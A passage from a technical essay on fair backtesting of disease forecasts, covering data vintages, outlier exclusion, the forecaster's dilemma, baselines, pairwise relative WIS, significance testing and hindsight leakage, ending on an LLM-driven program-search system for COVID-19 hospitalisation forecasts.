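For most backtests of disease counts, a fixed lag is the best main target, because it treats all weeks alike and doesn't change when someone repeats the analysis a year later. Setting it up takes four steps:

1. Before computing any scores, write down the data source, the date by which it files events, and the lag. The lag should be long enough for most reports to arrive, judging by revisions from before the first forecast origin.
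2. Look up each week's count in the vintage published L weeks after that week. With L = 1, the example gives 96, 120, 144, 192 and 240. No single vintage ever contained this series, so it is suitable for scoring but not as training data for any origin.
3. End the test early enough. With a 28-day horizon and a 60-day lag, the last forecast origin has to be at least 88 days before the last vintage in the archive.
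4. Save the result as a dated file and score every model against it. Ahmed also recommends storing the raw download with a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

When weekly totals are built from daily counts, the tester also has to decide whether to measure the lag from the end of the week or separately for each day. If the lag runs from the end of a week that starts on Sunday, Sunday's events have six more days to be reported than Saturday's. Wolffram and colleagues avoided this by measuring the lag separately for each day in their 40-day target. Either method is fair if the tester uses it for every week and every model.

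Scoring the same forecasts a second time against a late vintage takes little extra work. If the models rank the same against both vintages, the choice of target probably doesn't matter much. If the ranking changes, the tester should report both results and explain what each one measures.

A strict rule about vintages can exclude a lot of data. *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data* (2026) treats the first and later releases of US price indices as separate outcomes and requires a complete set of source data for each forecast. That requirement removed 27 forecasts and left 21 dates to score. A write-up should report such exclusions, because 21 dates are too few to establish small differences between models.

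### Negative counts in the target

Even after repairing a vintage for training, we still have to decide what to do when the count used for scoring is wrong. For example, the agency might delete old cases in week 5 and publish a count of −70.

Every count distribution gives a negative count such as −70 zero probability, so a single week with such a count makes every model's average log score infinite, and the averages can't be used to compare models. The ranked probability score, summed from zero upwards, gives a forecast the same score whether the observed count is −70 or zero.

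The WIS stays finite but is large. The −70 is 210 below the lower end of forecast A's interval, so the interval score is 90 + 10 × 210 = 2,190. The median is off by 250. The WIS is therefore (0.5 × 250 + 0.1 × 2,190)/1.5 ≈ 229, about the same as the total for 18 weeks that each score 12.7.

The bad value also favours whichever model predicted fewer cases. When the observed count is −70, forecast B scores 293, so forecast A beats it by 64 points. If 250 people actually fell ill that week, B was the better forecast by 36 points, so the artefact reversed the ranking.

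A later vintage sometimes solves the problem, as it did when Ohio moved its backlog of deaths to the right weeks. But agencies don't correct everything. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* notes that some large peaks and dips, especially around holidays, stayed in the US death data. The tester then has to decide whether to leave those weeks out.

### The forecaster's dilemma

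Leaving out weeks because of their observed counts can make a bad forecast look better than a good one. Lerch and colleagues call a version of this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. If people judge forecasts only after a disaster, forecasters benefit from always predicting one.

They demonstrate it with simulated outcomes. Each outcome is normally distributed around a mean that changes from case to case, and overall the outcomes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The perfect forecaster knows the current mean and the correct spread. The unconditional forecaster always issues the long-run distribution. The extremist has the same information as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast, which is a huge error on this scale. Lower scores are better:

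| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist forecaster scores by far the worst overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. This effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the current mean explain most of the variation, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme outcomes too.

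The explanation is that selecting outcomes changes which forecast is optimal. Suppose the true distribution is g(y) and the tester multiplies each score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. With the log score, for example, the forecast with the best expected score is no longer g but

f(y) = w(y)g(y) / Σ w(z)g(z)

Dropping outcomes gives them a weight of zero, so the best strategy is to forecast as if they could never happen.

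An outlier filter selects in the opposite direction from the selection in the table, but the same formula applies. Suppose next week brings about 200 cases with a probability of 80% and a surge to 400 with a probability of 20%. One forecaster gives these probabilities, and another gives the surge only 1%. Over all weeks, their expected log scores are 0.50 and 0.93 (lower is better), so the first forecaster is better. If the tester drops every count above 300 as implausible, the scores become 0.22 and 0.01, and the forecaster who understated the risk of a surge ranks first.

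Lerch and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in real forecasts of US growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model whose parameters and volatility could change over time beat a simple autoregressive model, with a CRPS of 0.292 against 0.330 for growth one quarter ahead. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, the simple model scored slightly better, with 0.654 against 0.659. On the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models implausibly seemed better at forecasting four quarters ahead than one. About ten quarters is a small sample, but the simulation shows that the problem would remain with a larger one.

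A tester who cares most about surges can weight the thresholds instead of the weeks. For counts, the threshold-weighted version of the ranked probability score is

Σ w(k) × (F(k) − 1(y ≤ k))²

with, for instance, w(k) = 1 for k of 300 or more and 0 below that. Every week still counts, including those when a model predicted a surge that never came, so the score stays proper. In the simulation, a weighted score of this kind put the perfect forecaster first again, at 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. The unconditional forecaster scored 0.019, however, so focusing on rare outcomes leaves little to distinguish two reasonable forecasts.

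### Safer rules for leaving weeks out

Of the rules that exclude counts based on their observed value, excluding negative counts is the least risky. No sensible forecast of new cases gives negative numbers any probability, so the rule doesn't give an advantage to forecasts that ignore a real possibility. But it misses many equally bad values. For example, if an agency deletes 115 old cases in a week with 250 new ones, it publishes 135, which the rule doesn't exclude.

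Outlier algorithms are riskier because they can remove real surges. A documented reporting fault, such as a health department's notice that it released a backlog on a certain day, is a safer reason to exclude a week because it applies whether the count looks high, low or normal. Agencies don't announce every fault, so some bad values will remain. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's *Data anomalies* (2021) describes a compromise, a standard process for labelling suspicious values separately for each place and type of count. Such a process prevents case-by-case decisions by someone who has already seen the scores, but any step that depends on the size of the count can still favour some models.

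Fixing the exclusion rule beforehand protects against a tester who chooses exclusions that favour a particular model, but the rule can still be a bad one. For example, dropping every count above 300 rewards overconfident models even if the tester chose that rule in advance.

Rules about observations should not be applied to forecasts. Bosse and colleagues removed a few wildly wrong forecasts, less than 0.2% of each model's total, so they would not obscure the effect of taking logs. They say a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts, because a model that sometimes fails badly would also do so in use.

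The European COVID-19 hub based its rule on revisions. Sherratt and colleagues defined a value as anomalous if any later release changed it by more than 5%, and removed forecasts for the week of the anomaly and the week after. The rule is automatic and doesn't depend directly on the size of the count. It works only if most values hardly change. In the five-week example, every count rises by 25%, so the rule would remove every forecast. It also flags small counts easily, since a change from 10 deaths to 11 is enough.

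A revision rule can still favour some models indirectly, because reporting often breaks down when an epidemic is at its worst. In November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind on their reports, and the first figures suddenly became much less complete. A 5% rule would tend to remove such weeks, which are often the hardest to forecast. Sherratt and colleagues accept that scoring against updated data without the exclusion is a valid alternative.

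A later analysis of the European forecasts put the anomalous weeks back. The project's file *eval by method* contains 88,141 scores with them and 78,277 without. The main model gave similar results either way, with no clear effect of a forecasting model's type or of whether it covered one country or several. In a secondary analysis, however, the p-value for the difference between single-country and multi-country models was 0.39 without the anomalous weeks and 0.02 with them. Reporting results with and without the exclusions lets readers see which findings depend on them.

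### Lopez and colleagues' evaluation of US case forecasts

The largest test of this kind is *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024), which evaluated 9.7 million forecasts from the US hub. Between July 2020 and December 2021, 24 teams made these forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead, about 97% of them for counties. For states and territories, only seven of 22 models beat the hub's baseline. When cases were rising during the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50%.

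The main analysis excluded every week with a negative count. Only two such weeks occurred among states and territories, one in Missouri in April 2021 and one in the US Virgin Islands in October 2020. The analysis also excluded a week in November 2021 for which Florida reported zero cases.

To check the effect of revisions, Lopez and colleagues compared the counts first reported for each week with those in the data of 2 April 2022. Of 4,241 weeks in 51 jurisdictions, 721 (17%) had at least one day with a revised count. This share doesn't measure the size of the revisions, and counts for the last weeks in the study had only had about 11 weeks to change. Removing all the revised weeks left the results essentially the same.

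For the second check, they flagged outliers by the same kind of three-method majority vote as Delphi's outlier tool. They report that 686 of 27,489 weeks, or about 3%, contained an outlier. But 27,489 is exactly 51 jurisdictions × 77 weeks × 7 days, so it probably counts days, not weeks. In that case, the share of weeks with an outlier could be from 2.5% to 17%, depending on how the flagged days cluster. Removing the affected weeks and the week after each one again gave similar results.

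These checks support the finding about how each model's WIS varied between phases of the epidemic. Lopez and colleagues reran only the regression behind that finding, and it used the logarithm of the WIS, which reduces the influence of extreme scores. A ranking by average WIS in raw counts could be more sensitive to a few weeks with extreme scores. Lopez and colleagues also list the changing record of cases as a limitation, because it gave the forecasts varying targets.

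The analysis by phase is subject to a version of the forecaster's dilemma, because Lopez and colleagues sorted the forecast weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases by each week's estimated reproduction number, which nobody knew at the forecast origin. This sorting makes even good forecasts look too low in the rising weeks, but it can't fully explain the poor results, because coverage was also low across all weeks. Only one model's 95% intervals contained at least 90% of the observed counts at the national, state and county levels, and the lowest coverage was 23%.

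## Comparing models across dates, places and horizons

An average WIS of 40 could be excellent for a winter wave in Texas but poor for a quiet summer in Vermont. Forecast hubs therefore compare each model with a simple baseline scored on the same dates, places and horizons.

### The last-value baseline

The hubs' baseline predicts that future counts will equal the latest one. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus forecasts, gives the formula

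Yₜ₊ₕ = Yₜ + δₕ

where Yₜ is the latest count and δₕ is a random change over h weeks. The intervals come from past changes in the series:

1. Compute every week-to-week change in the vintage.
2. Add a copy of each change with the opposite sign. Rises and falls are then equally likely, so the median stays at the latest count.
3. Draw h changes at random and add them to the latest count. Repeat this many times.
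4. Replace negative results with zero and read off the quantiles.

In the five-week example, the vintage at the end of week 4 contains the counts 100, 125, 144 and 160. The weekly changes are 25, 19 and 16, so the program draws from ±25, ±19 and ±16. The 80% interval runs from 135 to 185 for week 5 and from 119 to 201 for week 6. A real baseline would use a much longer history.

If weekly changes are independent, the spread four weeks ahead is twice the spread one week ahead. But during a wave, one rise tends to follow another, so the true four-week changes are more spread out than that. The version in CMU Delphi's *Introducing the flatline forecaster* avoids assuming independence by measuring how far off the last-value forecast was at each horizon, separately for each place.

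The baseline needs to be built from the same data vintage as the models. If it is built from that vintage, it scores 76.7 for week 5 against the settled count of 250. If it is built from the settled counts of 100, 125, 150 and 200, its interval widens to 150–250 and its score falls to 23.3. The model forecast that scored 42.7 in the earlier example therefore has a relative WIS of 0.56 against the vintage baseline and 1.83 against the settled one. The sample code in *quantile baseline* downloads a series that ends in May 2021 as it stood in October 2021, so anyone using it for a backtest has to change the as-of date.

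The code also cleans outliers twice before fitting, because one outlier can hide another nearby. Without cleaning, a backlog reported in the latest week becomes the forecast for the next four weeks. In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, the baseline's worst errors tended to follow such outliers, while most other models were little affected by them. Some of those models' advantage over the baseline may therefore come from better data cleaning.

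The choice of baseline can affect how good the models look. *Mind the Baseline* tested ten kinds of baseline on forecasts from COVID-19 and flu hubs. The share of flu models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93% depending on the baseline, and some baselines also changed the models' ranking. The baseline can change the ranking if the tester computes a ratio for each place or week and then averages the ratios, but not if the tester divides every model's overall average score by the same number.

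Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, compared 13 teams' forecasts over ten weeks in autumn 2020 with three baselines. The first repeated the last value, the second extended the latest growth rate and the third used exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method. The table shows average WIS for Germany:

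| Target | Last value | Latest growth rate | Exponential smoothing | Median ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 12,998 | 10,522 | 11,014 | 8,094 |
| Cases, 2 weeks ahead | 25,543 | 26,195 | 28,625 | 25,017 |
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 263 | 134 | 190 | 135 |
| Deaths, 2 weeks ahead | 510 | 246 | 415 | 216 |

For deaths one week ahead, the ensemble's error was about half that of the last-value baseline but no lower than that of the growth-rate baseline. German deaths rose steadily throughout the study, so the last-value baseline, which predicts no change, was easy to beat. It was hard to beat for cases two weeks ahead because cases were flat for about half of the study. A backtest should include at least one baseline that follows the trend and, for seasonal diseases, one based on the same weeks of earlier years.

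### What an average score hides

An average WIS mostly reflects the places and weeks with the largest counts. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* therefore averages over the 50 states and leaves out the national forecasts, whose large scores would dominate the average. It also leaves out the territories, where deaths were often near zero, because covering them would by itself lower a model's average. Even among the states, all but one model had a higher mean WIS than median WIS, a sign that a few very poor forecasts raised the mean.

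Here are average scores for two invented models in one large place and three small ones:

| Place | Baseline | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 | 800 | 1,100 |
| Each of three small places | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| Average over the four places, relative to the baseline | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Geometric mean of the four ratios to the baseline | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.70 |

Model A scores better on the ordinary average because it does better in the large place. Model B does better in most places, so it scores better on the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four ratios. Model A is the better choice for a national agency that wants to minimise total error, and B for a tester who wants a model that works in a typical place.

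Error ratios need a geometric mean because their ordinary average can make each of two models look worse than the other. If one model has half the other's error in one place and twice its error in another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25. Dividing the other way round also gives 1.25, so each model seems 25% worse than the other. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a study of forecasts for AI training runs, uses geometric means for this reason.

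Geometric means are sensitive to scores near zero. If the baseline is almost exactly right in one small place, a model's ratio there can be in the hundreds. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a general forecasting benchmark, limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. It is also better to average scores over many dates within each place before taking ratios. Taking a geometric mean of single-forecast scores amounts to averaging their logarithms, which makes a proper score improper.

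Scoring the forecasts on the log scale is another way to give small places more weight. It can change whether a model beats the baseline. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the GT-FluFNP model's relative WIS for 2021–22 was 1.03 on counts and 0.98 on the log scale.

Any single figure also hides differences between horizons. In the US mortality forecasts, the baseline's average WIS was 35.8 one week ahead and 70.1 four weeks ahead. Eleven models beat it one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. Every model did worse at longer horizons, but the baseline generally worsened faster. Because scores roughly double between one and four weeks ahead, an average over all horizons gives the longest ones the most weight.

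For the same forecasts, only the hub's ensemble beat the baseline in every place. Its relative WIS was 0.4 in New York and 0.9 in Vermont.

Comparing models by epidemic phase is subject to the forecaster's dilemma if the tester sorts weeks by how cases later changed, as Lopez and colleagues did. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* instead divides the period into four long blocks, most of which contain both a rise and a fall. The top-ranked model varied by block.

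Ranks help to show how consistent a model is. If n models made the same forecast and one of them ranked r-th, its standardised rank is

1 − (r − 1)/(n − 1)

which is 1 for the best and 0 for the worst. The ensemble was in the top half for more than 75% of its US mortality forecasts, although it made the single best forecast less often than any other model. Two models had ranks clustered near both ends of the scale. Their intervals were often too narrow, so they did very well when the centre was right and very badly when it wasn't. Ranks ignore the size of an error, however, so they can't replace average scores.

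### Missing forecasts

Models that skip difficult weeks can look better than equally good models that forecast every week. Suppose two models would both score 10 in easy weeks and 50 in hard weeks, where lower scores are better. If half the weeks are hard, the model that forecasts every week averages 30, while the one that skips the hard weeks averages 10.

The same thing happens when models cover different kinds of counts. scoringutils' *Handling missing forecasts* uses four models from the European COVID-19 hub. One of them, UMass-MechBayes, forecast only deaths, which are far less numerous than cases:

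| Model | Average WIS, all available forecasts | Average WIS, shared forecasts only |
|---|---|---|
| UMass-MechBayes | 53 | 50 |
| Hub ensemble | 8,993 | 41 |
| EpiNow2 | 10,827 | 67 |
| Hub baseline | 14,321 | 159 |

The ensemble is better than UMass-MechBayes when the comparison is restricted to the forecasts that all four models made. Without that restriction, UMass-MechBayes seems about 170 times better. The restriction discards 411 of 887 scores, including every score for cases.

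Filling the gaps with invented scores keeps all the data, but the result depends on the scores chosen. If UMass-MechBayes gets the worst score that any model received for each missing forecast, its average becomes 15,390, the worst of the four. Using the baseline's scores instead gives 14,268, slightly better than the baseline, and using the average of the other models' scores gives 11,236. None of these figures is much evidence of how well the model would have forecast cases.

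Filling in scores for missing forecasts makes more sense when few are missing. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues announced before their study that they would fill in the worst score, so that teams would gain nothing by skipping weeks that were hard to predict. They reported no average for a model with more than a third of its forecasts missing.

In a backtest, forecasts usually go missing because the fitting program crashed or failed to converge, which may happen most often when the data are unusual. The tester can avoid gaps by choosing a fallback in advance, such as issuing the baseline forecast whenever the model fails. A health department using the model would also need a fallback, so the fallback's errors should count in the model's score.

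### Pairwise relative WIS

Live hub forecasts nearly always have gaps, so the hubs compute relative WIS from pairs of models:

1. For each pair, find the forecasts that both models made. Divide the first model's mean WIS on those forecasts by the second's.
2. For each model, take the geometric mean of its ratios to all the models, including a ratio of 1 to itself.
3. Divide the result by the baseline's geometric mean, so that the baseline has a relative WIS of 1.

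If no forecasts are missing, the pairwise calculation gives the model's mean WIS divided by the baseline's, as Ray and colleagues point out. A backtest that runs every model at every origin can therefore compute that ratio directly.

The method corrects only part of the distortion from missing forecasts. Call the complete model in the example A and the one that skips hard weeks B, and let the baseline score 20 in easy weeks and 60 in hard ones:

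| Model | Ratio to A | Ratio to B | Ratio to baseline | Geometric mean | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Baseline | 1.33 | 2 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.00 |

The direct comparison between A and B correctly gives 1, but B still gets the better relative WIS because it forecast only the easy weeks, when the baseline's score was twice the models'. In the hard weeks, which B skipped, the baseline's score was only 20% higher than the models'. If the baseline had scored 100 in the hard weeks, A and B would have tied. The method therefore works well when a model's advantage over its rivals is about the same in the weeks it skips as in the weeks it forecasts.

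B's missing forecasts also change A's relative WIS, which would be 0.75 instead of 0.66 if B had forecast every week. Adding or removing a third model can therefore change the other two models' relative WIS, so values from different sets of models are not strictly comparable.

No ratio can be calculated for two models with no forecasts in common. Bosse and colleagues advise comparing only models that made at least half of the forecasts, so any two of them will nearly always overlap. The US mortality evaluation included only models with forecasts in at least 60% of weeks. Such rules can exclude a good model that covers only a few places.

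### How much evidence the scores contain

A backtest with 30 weekly origins provides much less evidence than 30 independent forecasts. Four-week forecasts made one week apart share three of their four weeks, so an unexpected surge in those weeks makes both less accurate. If each week adds an independent error of similar size, forecast errors from origins one, two and three weeks apart have correlations of about 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

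To compare two models, the tester subtracts one model's score from the other's at every origin. Let these differences have the same correlations. The effective sample size is then

n / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n)ρₖ)

where n is the number of origins and ρₖ is the correlation between differences k weeks apart. With 30 origins, the denominator is 3.83 and the effective sample is about 8.

Suppose one model's WIS is better by 6 on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 15. Treating the 30 origins as independent gives a standard error of 15/√30 = 2.7, so the advantage is 2.2 standard errors and looks significant. With an effective sample of about 8, the standard error is 5.4 and the advantage is only 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

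Forecasts for different places also go wrong together, because a new variant or a holiday affects them all. If score differences in P places all have correlation r with each other, the places carry as much information as

P / (1 + (P − 1)r)

independent ones. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 3.2. Replacing the states with 3,000 counties would raise it only to 3.3 if the correlation stayed the same. More years of data would help much more than more places.

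### Testing a difference between two models

The *Diebold–Mariano test*, which two economists published in 1995, allows for overlap between forecasts. If d̄ is the average score difference over n origins and the horizon is h weeks, the statistic is

DM = d̄ / √((γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γₕ₋₁)/n)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k weeks apart. If the models are equally good, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. In the example, DM is about 1.1. For 30 origins and a four-week horizon, a common small-sample correction multiplies DM by 0.88, which lowers it to about 1.0.

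The test needs only the differences in scores, so it works with the WIS or any other score. When a backtest covers many places, the tester should first average the differences across places at each origin. Estimating covariances from 30 numbers is unreliable and sometimes gives a negative variance. Giving less weight to the longer lags keeps the variance from being negative. The formula also stops at lag h − 1, but score differences can stay correlated for longer if one model does better throughout a wave.

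Common software offers simpler tests that don't account for the overlap. The scoringutils function *get_pairwise_comparisons* computes p-values with a signed-rank test or a permutation test, which randomly swaps the two models' scores. Bosse and colleagues warn that these tests assume independent observations and so find too many significant differences. They suggest averaging the scores of all forecasts made on the same date before testing. Averaging deals with the correlation between places, but four-week forecasts from neighbouring dates still overlap.

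*Block resampling* gives an interval for almost any summary, including relative WIS:

1. Divide the origins into overlapping blocks of consecutive weeks. Each block should be at least as long as the horizon, and longer if one model tends to stay ahead for months.
2. Draw blocks at random with replacement until there are as many origins as in the original backtest. Each block brings the scores for all places, horizons and models with it.
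3. Recompute the whole comparison from the drawn scores.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results.

Keeping all places together when resampling preserves the correlation between them. With 30 origins and five-week blocks, each repetition uses only six blocks, so the interval is rough. Resampling also can't show what would happen in a kind of wave absent from the test period.

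Testing many pairs of models produces false positives. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if all the models were equally good, an average of 9.5 pairs would test as different at the 5% level. The tester can adjust the p-values for this, or name one main comparison before running the backtest.

Revisions can make the test unreliable, as Todd Clark and Michael McCracken showed in 2009 for forecasts from linear regressions. Fitting an ordinary regression makes its errors uncorrelated with the predictors in the training data. If revisions are predictable, however, the forecast's errors against the revised counts are correlated with the predictors. Sampling errors in the coefficients then affect the uncertainty of the average score difference. The usual formula leaves out this effect, so the true standard error may be larger or smaller than the formula gives.

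Backfill is a predictable revision of this kind. Clark and McCracken's formulas don't directly cover a WIS comparison of complex epidemic models, but training the model on counts at the same lag as the scoring target should remove much of the mismatch that causes the problem.

### The European hub evaluation

Sherratt and colleagues faced most of these problems when they evaluated live forecasts from the European hub from March 2021 to March 2022. Teams forecast weekly COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 countries, one to four weeks ahead. The hub received forecasts from 48 models, and Sherratt and colleagues compared 29 of them with the hub's ensemble. Few models covered every country and week, so they used pairwise relative WIS, scaled to the last-value baseline.

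The researchers calculated a separate relative WIS for each combination of model, country, horizon and type of count. The ensemble's median was 0.71, with half of its values between 0.61 and 0.88. For the individual models the median was 1.04, so a typical model did slightly worse than a forecast that repeated the last value.

The ensemble beat 83% of the individual models' scores for cases and 91% for deaths. These percentages count scores rather than models, so they depend heavily on the models with the widest coverage. For cases, a model that covered all 32 countries at four horizons contributed 128 scores, while one that covered only its own country contributed four.

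Separating the horizons shows a difference between cases and deaths:

| Ensemble's median relative WIS | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 |

Sherratt and colleagues give two main reasons why COVID-19 deaths were easier to forecast than cases. One infection typically led to the next in less than a week, so case forecasts more than two weeks ahead worked only if transmission and testing stayed stable. Deaths follow infections after a long and variable delay, which smooths the series and gives forecasters some warning.

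The team also rebuilt the ensemble in several ways. For deaths one week ahead, the mean of the models' forecasts had an average ratio to the baseline of 1.81, against 0.61 for the median. A few very bad forecasts could account for much of this gap, since these are ordinary averages of ratios, but the median did better for every target except cases one week ahead. The hub used the mean until July 2021, then switched to the median because extreme forecasts had made the intervals far too wide. The main results therefore mix two ensemble methods.

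Sherratt and colleagues ran no formal significance tests because it is unclear how best to apply the Diebold–Mariano test to many models. The ensemble's lead over typical models is large and appears in most countries, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for small differences between individual models is much weaker.

### Ensemble size and composition

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used the same forecasts in *The influence of ensemble size and composition* to study how many models an ensemble needs. Simply comparing weeks with many models to weeks with few would confuse the effect of the number of models with the effect of the state of the epidemic. Australia's official ensemble, which averaged 3.03 models, had this problem. According to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, all four teams took part only during the first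 Omicron wave, when the ensemble did worst, so the data can't show whether a fourth model helped.

Becker and colleagues avoided this by building new ensembles from old forecasts. They used forecasts from 52 weekly dates for Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France, and kept models that had forecast on at least half of the dates. For each country, they formed every possible ensemble of two or more models. For example, ten models give 210 ensembles of four. They took the median of each ensemble's members and required all members to be available on at least half of the dates.

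Different ensembles were available on different dates, so the team scored them with the pairwise method. They scaled the results to an ensemble of all available models. This ensemble used the median throughout, which removed the effect of the hub's change of method.

Most of the improvement came from increasing the ensemble size from two models to four. Nearly all ensembles of four or more models beat the last-value baseline. Larger ensembles also differed less from one another, partly because they shared more members. Combining different types of model, such as statistical and mechanistic ones, gave no clear benefit.

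Some small ensembles beat the full one, but a forecaster would have had to choose them in advance. The team tested whether recent performance could guide that choice by selecting the best 3, 5, 8 or 10 models at each date, based on the previous four weeks. They excluded the latest two-week forecasts, whose outcomes weren't known yet. On average, the selected ensembles scored about the same as the full one, though they did better in some countries and worse in others.

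Becker and colleagues recommend combining about four to six models with an unweighted median. Their pool had no near-copies and no models that were poor all year, so a hub that has either might still gain from selecting models. For deaths, models that had recently done badly were slightly more likely to drop out the following week, so forecasts were not missing entirely at random.

A model's own score also doesn't show how much it adds to an ensemble, so *Beyond forecast leaderboards* (2024) proposes a separate measure of importance. In the German and Polish study, the exponential smoothing baseline had a mediocre WIS because its intervals were so wide. But Bracher and colleagues think it helped the ensemble, because most other models' intervals were too narrow.

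## How finalised data flatter a forecast, and how to detect it

Scoring two models on the same dates, places and horizons doesn't make a comparison fair if one of them had better data. In the five-week example, suppose one model forecasts week 5 by repeating the last growth ratio, and its rival simply repeats the last count. Each forecast is a single number, so its WIS is its absolute error, measured here against the settled count of 250:

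| Data for the growth model | Data for the last-value model | Errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vintage | Vintage | 72 and 90 | 0.80 |
| Finalised | Finalised | 17 and 50 | 0.33 |
| Finalised | Vintage | 17 and 90 | 0.19 |

With the data available at the time, the growth model beats its rival by 20%. Giving both models finalised data exaggerates that lead, and giving finalised data only to the growth model exaggerates it further. Researchers often end up with this last design without meaning to, because they run a new model on today's download and compare it with forecasts that other teams submitted to a hub at the time. The ratio they get is

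apparent ratio = fair ratio × (model's WIS on finalised data / model's WIS on vintages)

In the example, this is 72/90 × 17/72 = 17/90.

Hub evaluations don't have this problem, because every team submitted its forecasts before the outcome was known. All the models worked from unrevised data, so none gained an advantage from later revisions. That is why Lopez and colleagues found that removing revised weeks hardly changed their results. Their finding doesn't justify using finalised data in a backtest.

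### The same models on vintages and on finalised data

*Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest measurement of the effect. It tests whether five extra data series, including insurance claims, a survey and Google searches about loss of smell or taste, improve forecasts of COVID-19 case rates in 306 US hospital regions. The simplest model predicted seven quantiles of the case rate from the current rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. Five other models each added one of the extra series at the same three lags.

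They forecast 7 to 21 days ahead every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020. Each day they refitted every model on the latest 21 days of that day's vintage. Pooling the regions gave each fit 306 × 21 = 6,426 training examples, despite the short window.

They then repeated the whole experiment with finalised data, and the apparent scores improved by up to 10%. That is a large gain for these models, since on vintages even the best of them had a WIS only about 20% below the last-value baseline's, and about 10% below it at the longest horizons.

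Finalised data also changed the ranking of the models. Two of the extra series used insurance claims from different sources to measure the percentage of outpatient visits for COVID-like symptoms. On finalised data, the models using each series performed about equally well, and both series seemed worth having. On vintages, the model using claims from the company Change Healthcare did no better than the simplest model, while the other model did clearly better. The Change Healthcare figures changed more after publication. A health department relying on the finalised-data test could have paid for a data feed that gave its case forecasts almost no benefit.

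Even the main experiment included some hindsight in one of its five data series. McDonald and colleagues used the final Google search values with no delay, although Google only began publishing them in September 2020 and did so at least a week late for the rest of that year. They argued that Google had no reason to revise the values and could have published them sooner. This is a reasonable way to test what search data could offer. But the model that used search data was the only one that beat the simplest model on average when cases were rising, and no forecaster at the time could have run it in that form.

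They also checked for a different kind of false improvement. Adding any extra input, even a meaningless one, can sometimes steady a model's estimates, so they replaced each series with random draws from its own history and reran the forecasts. The improvement disappeared, which suggests that it came from the information in the real series. This check can't detect leaked revisions, because random draws remove the leaked information along with the legitimate information.

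### When hindsight makes a forecast look worse

Finalised data don't give an upper limit on a model's real-time performance if the scoring target is the first release. In the example, the first published count for week 5 is 200. The growth model predicts 178 from the vintage, which is 22 too low, and 267 from finalised data, which is 67 too high. The vintage forecast is closer because the vintage counts and the first published count are both incomplete.

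Ahmed found the same reversal in simulated monthly data. An autoregressive model given the original history had an average error of 0.98 against first releases, and its 80% intervals contained 81% of them. When the model was given a revised history, the error rose to 1.17 and the coverage fell to 65%. Errors in the first releases persisted from month to month, so the original history helped predict the next release's error, and the revisions removed that information. These results cover only 48 forecasts of simulated data, but the same can happen wherever reporting errors persist.

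Revised predictors can also leak information when the outcome is never revised. *Forecasting through the Rear-View Mirror* (2014) examined forecasts of US government bond returns from economic statistics. Past bond prices are not revised, but revisions to the statistics accounted for a sizable share of the apparent predictive power, partly because bond prices respond to news in the revisions. A backtest that uses revised figures before their release date gives the model news that the market did not yet have.

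### AI-written models and the US COVID-19 hub

A prominent recent case involves forecasting programs written by AI. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; published in Nature in 2026) describes a Google system called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). In ERA, a large language model writes a program, runs it and gets a score. The system then chooses an earlier program to rewrite, usually one that scored well but sometimes one it has explored less. For COVID-19, each search produced 2,000 programs.

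The task, set by the CDC's COVID-19 hub in the 2024–25 season, was to forecast weekly hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. For each forecasting period, ERA searched for the program with the best WIS over the previous six weeks and used it to make the forecasts that followed. Its mean WIS over the season was 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble.

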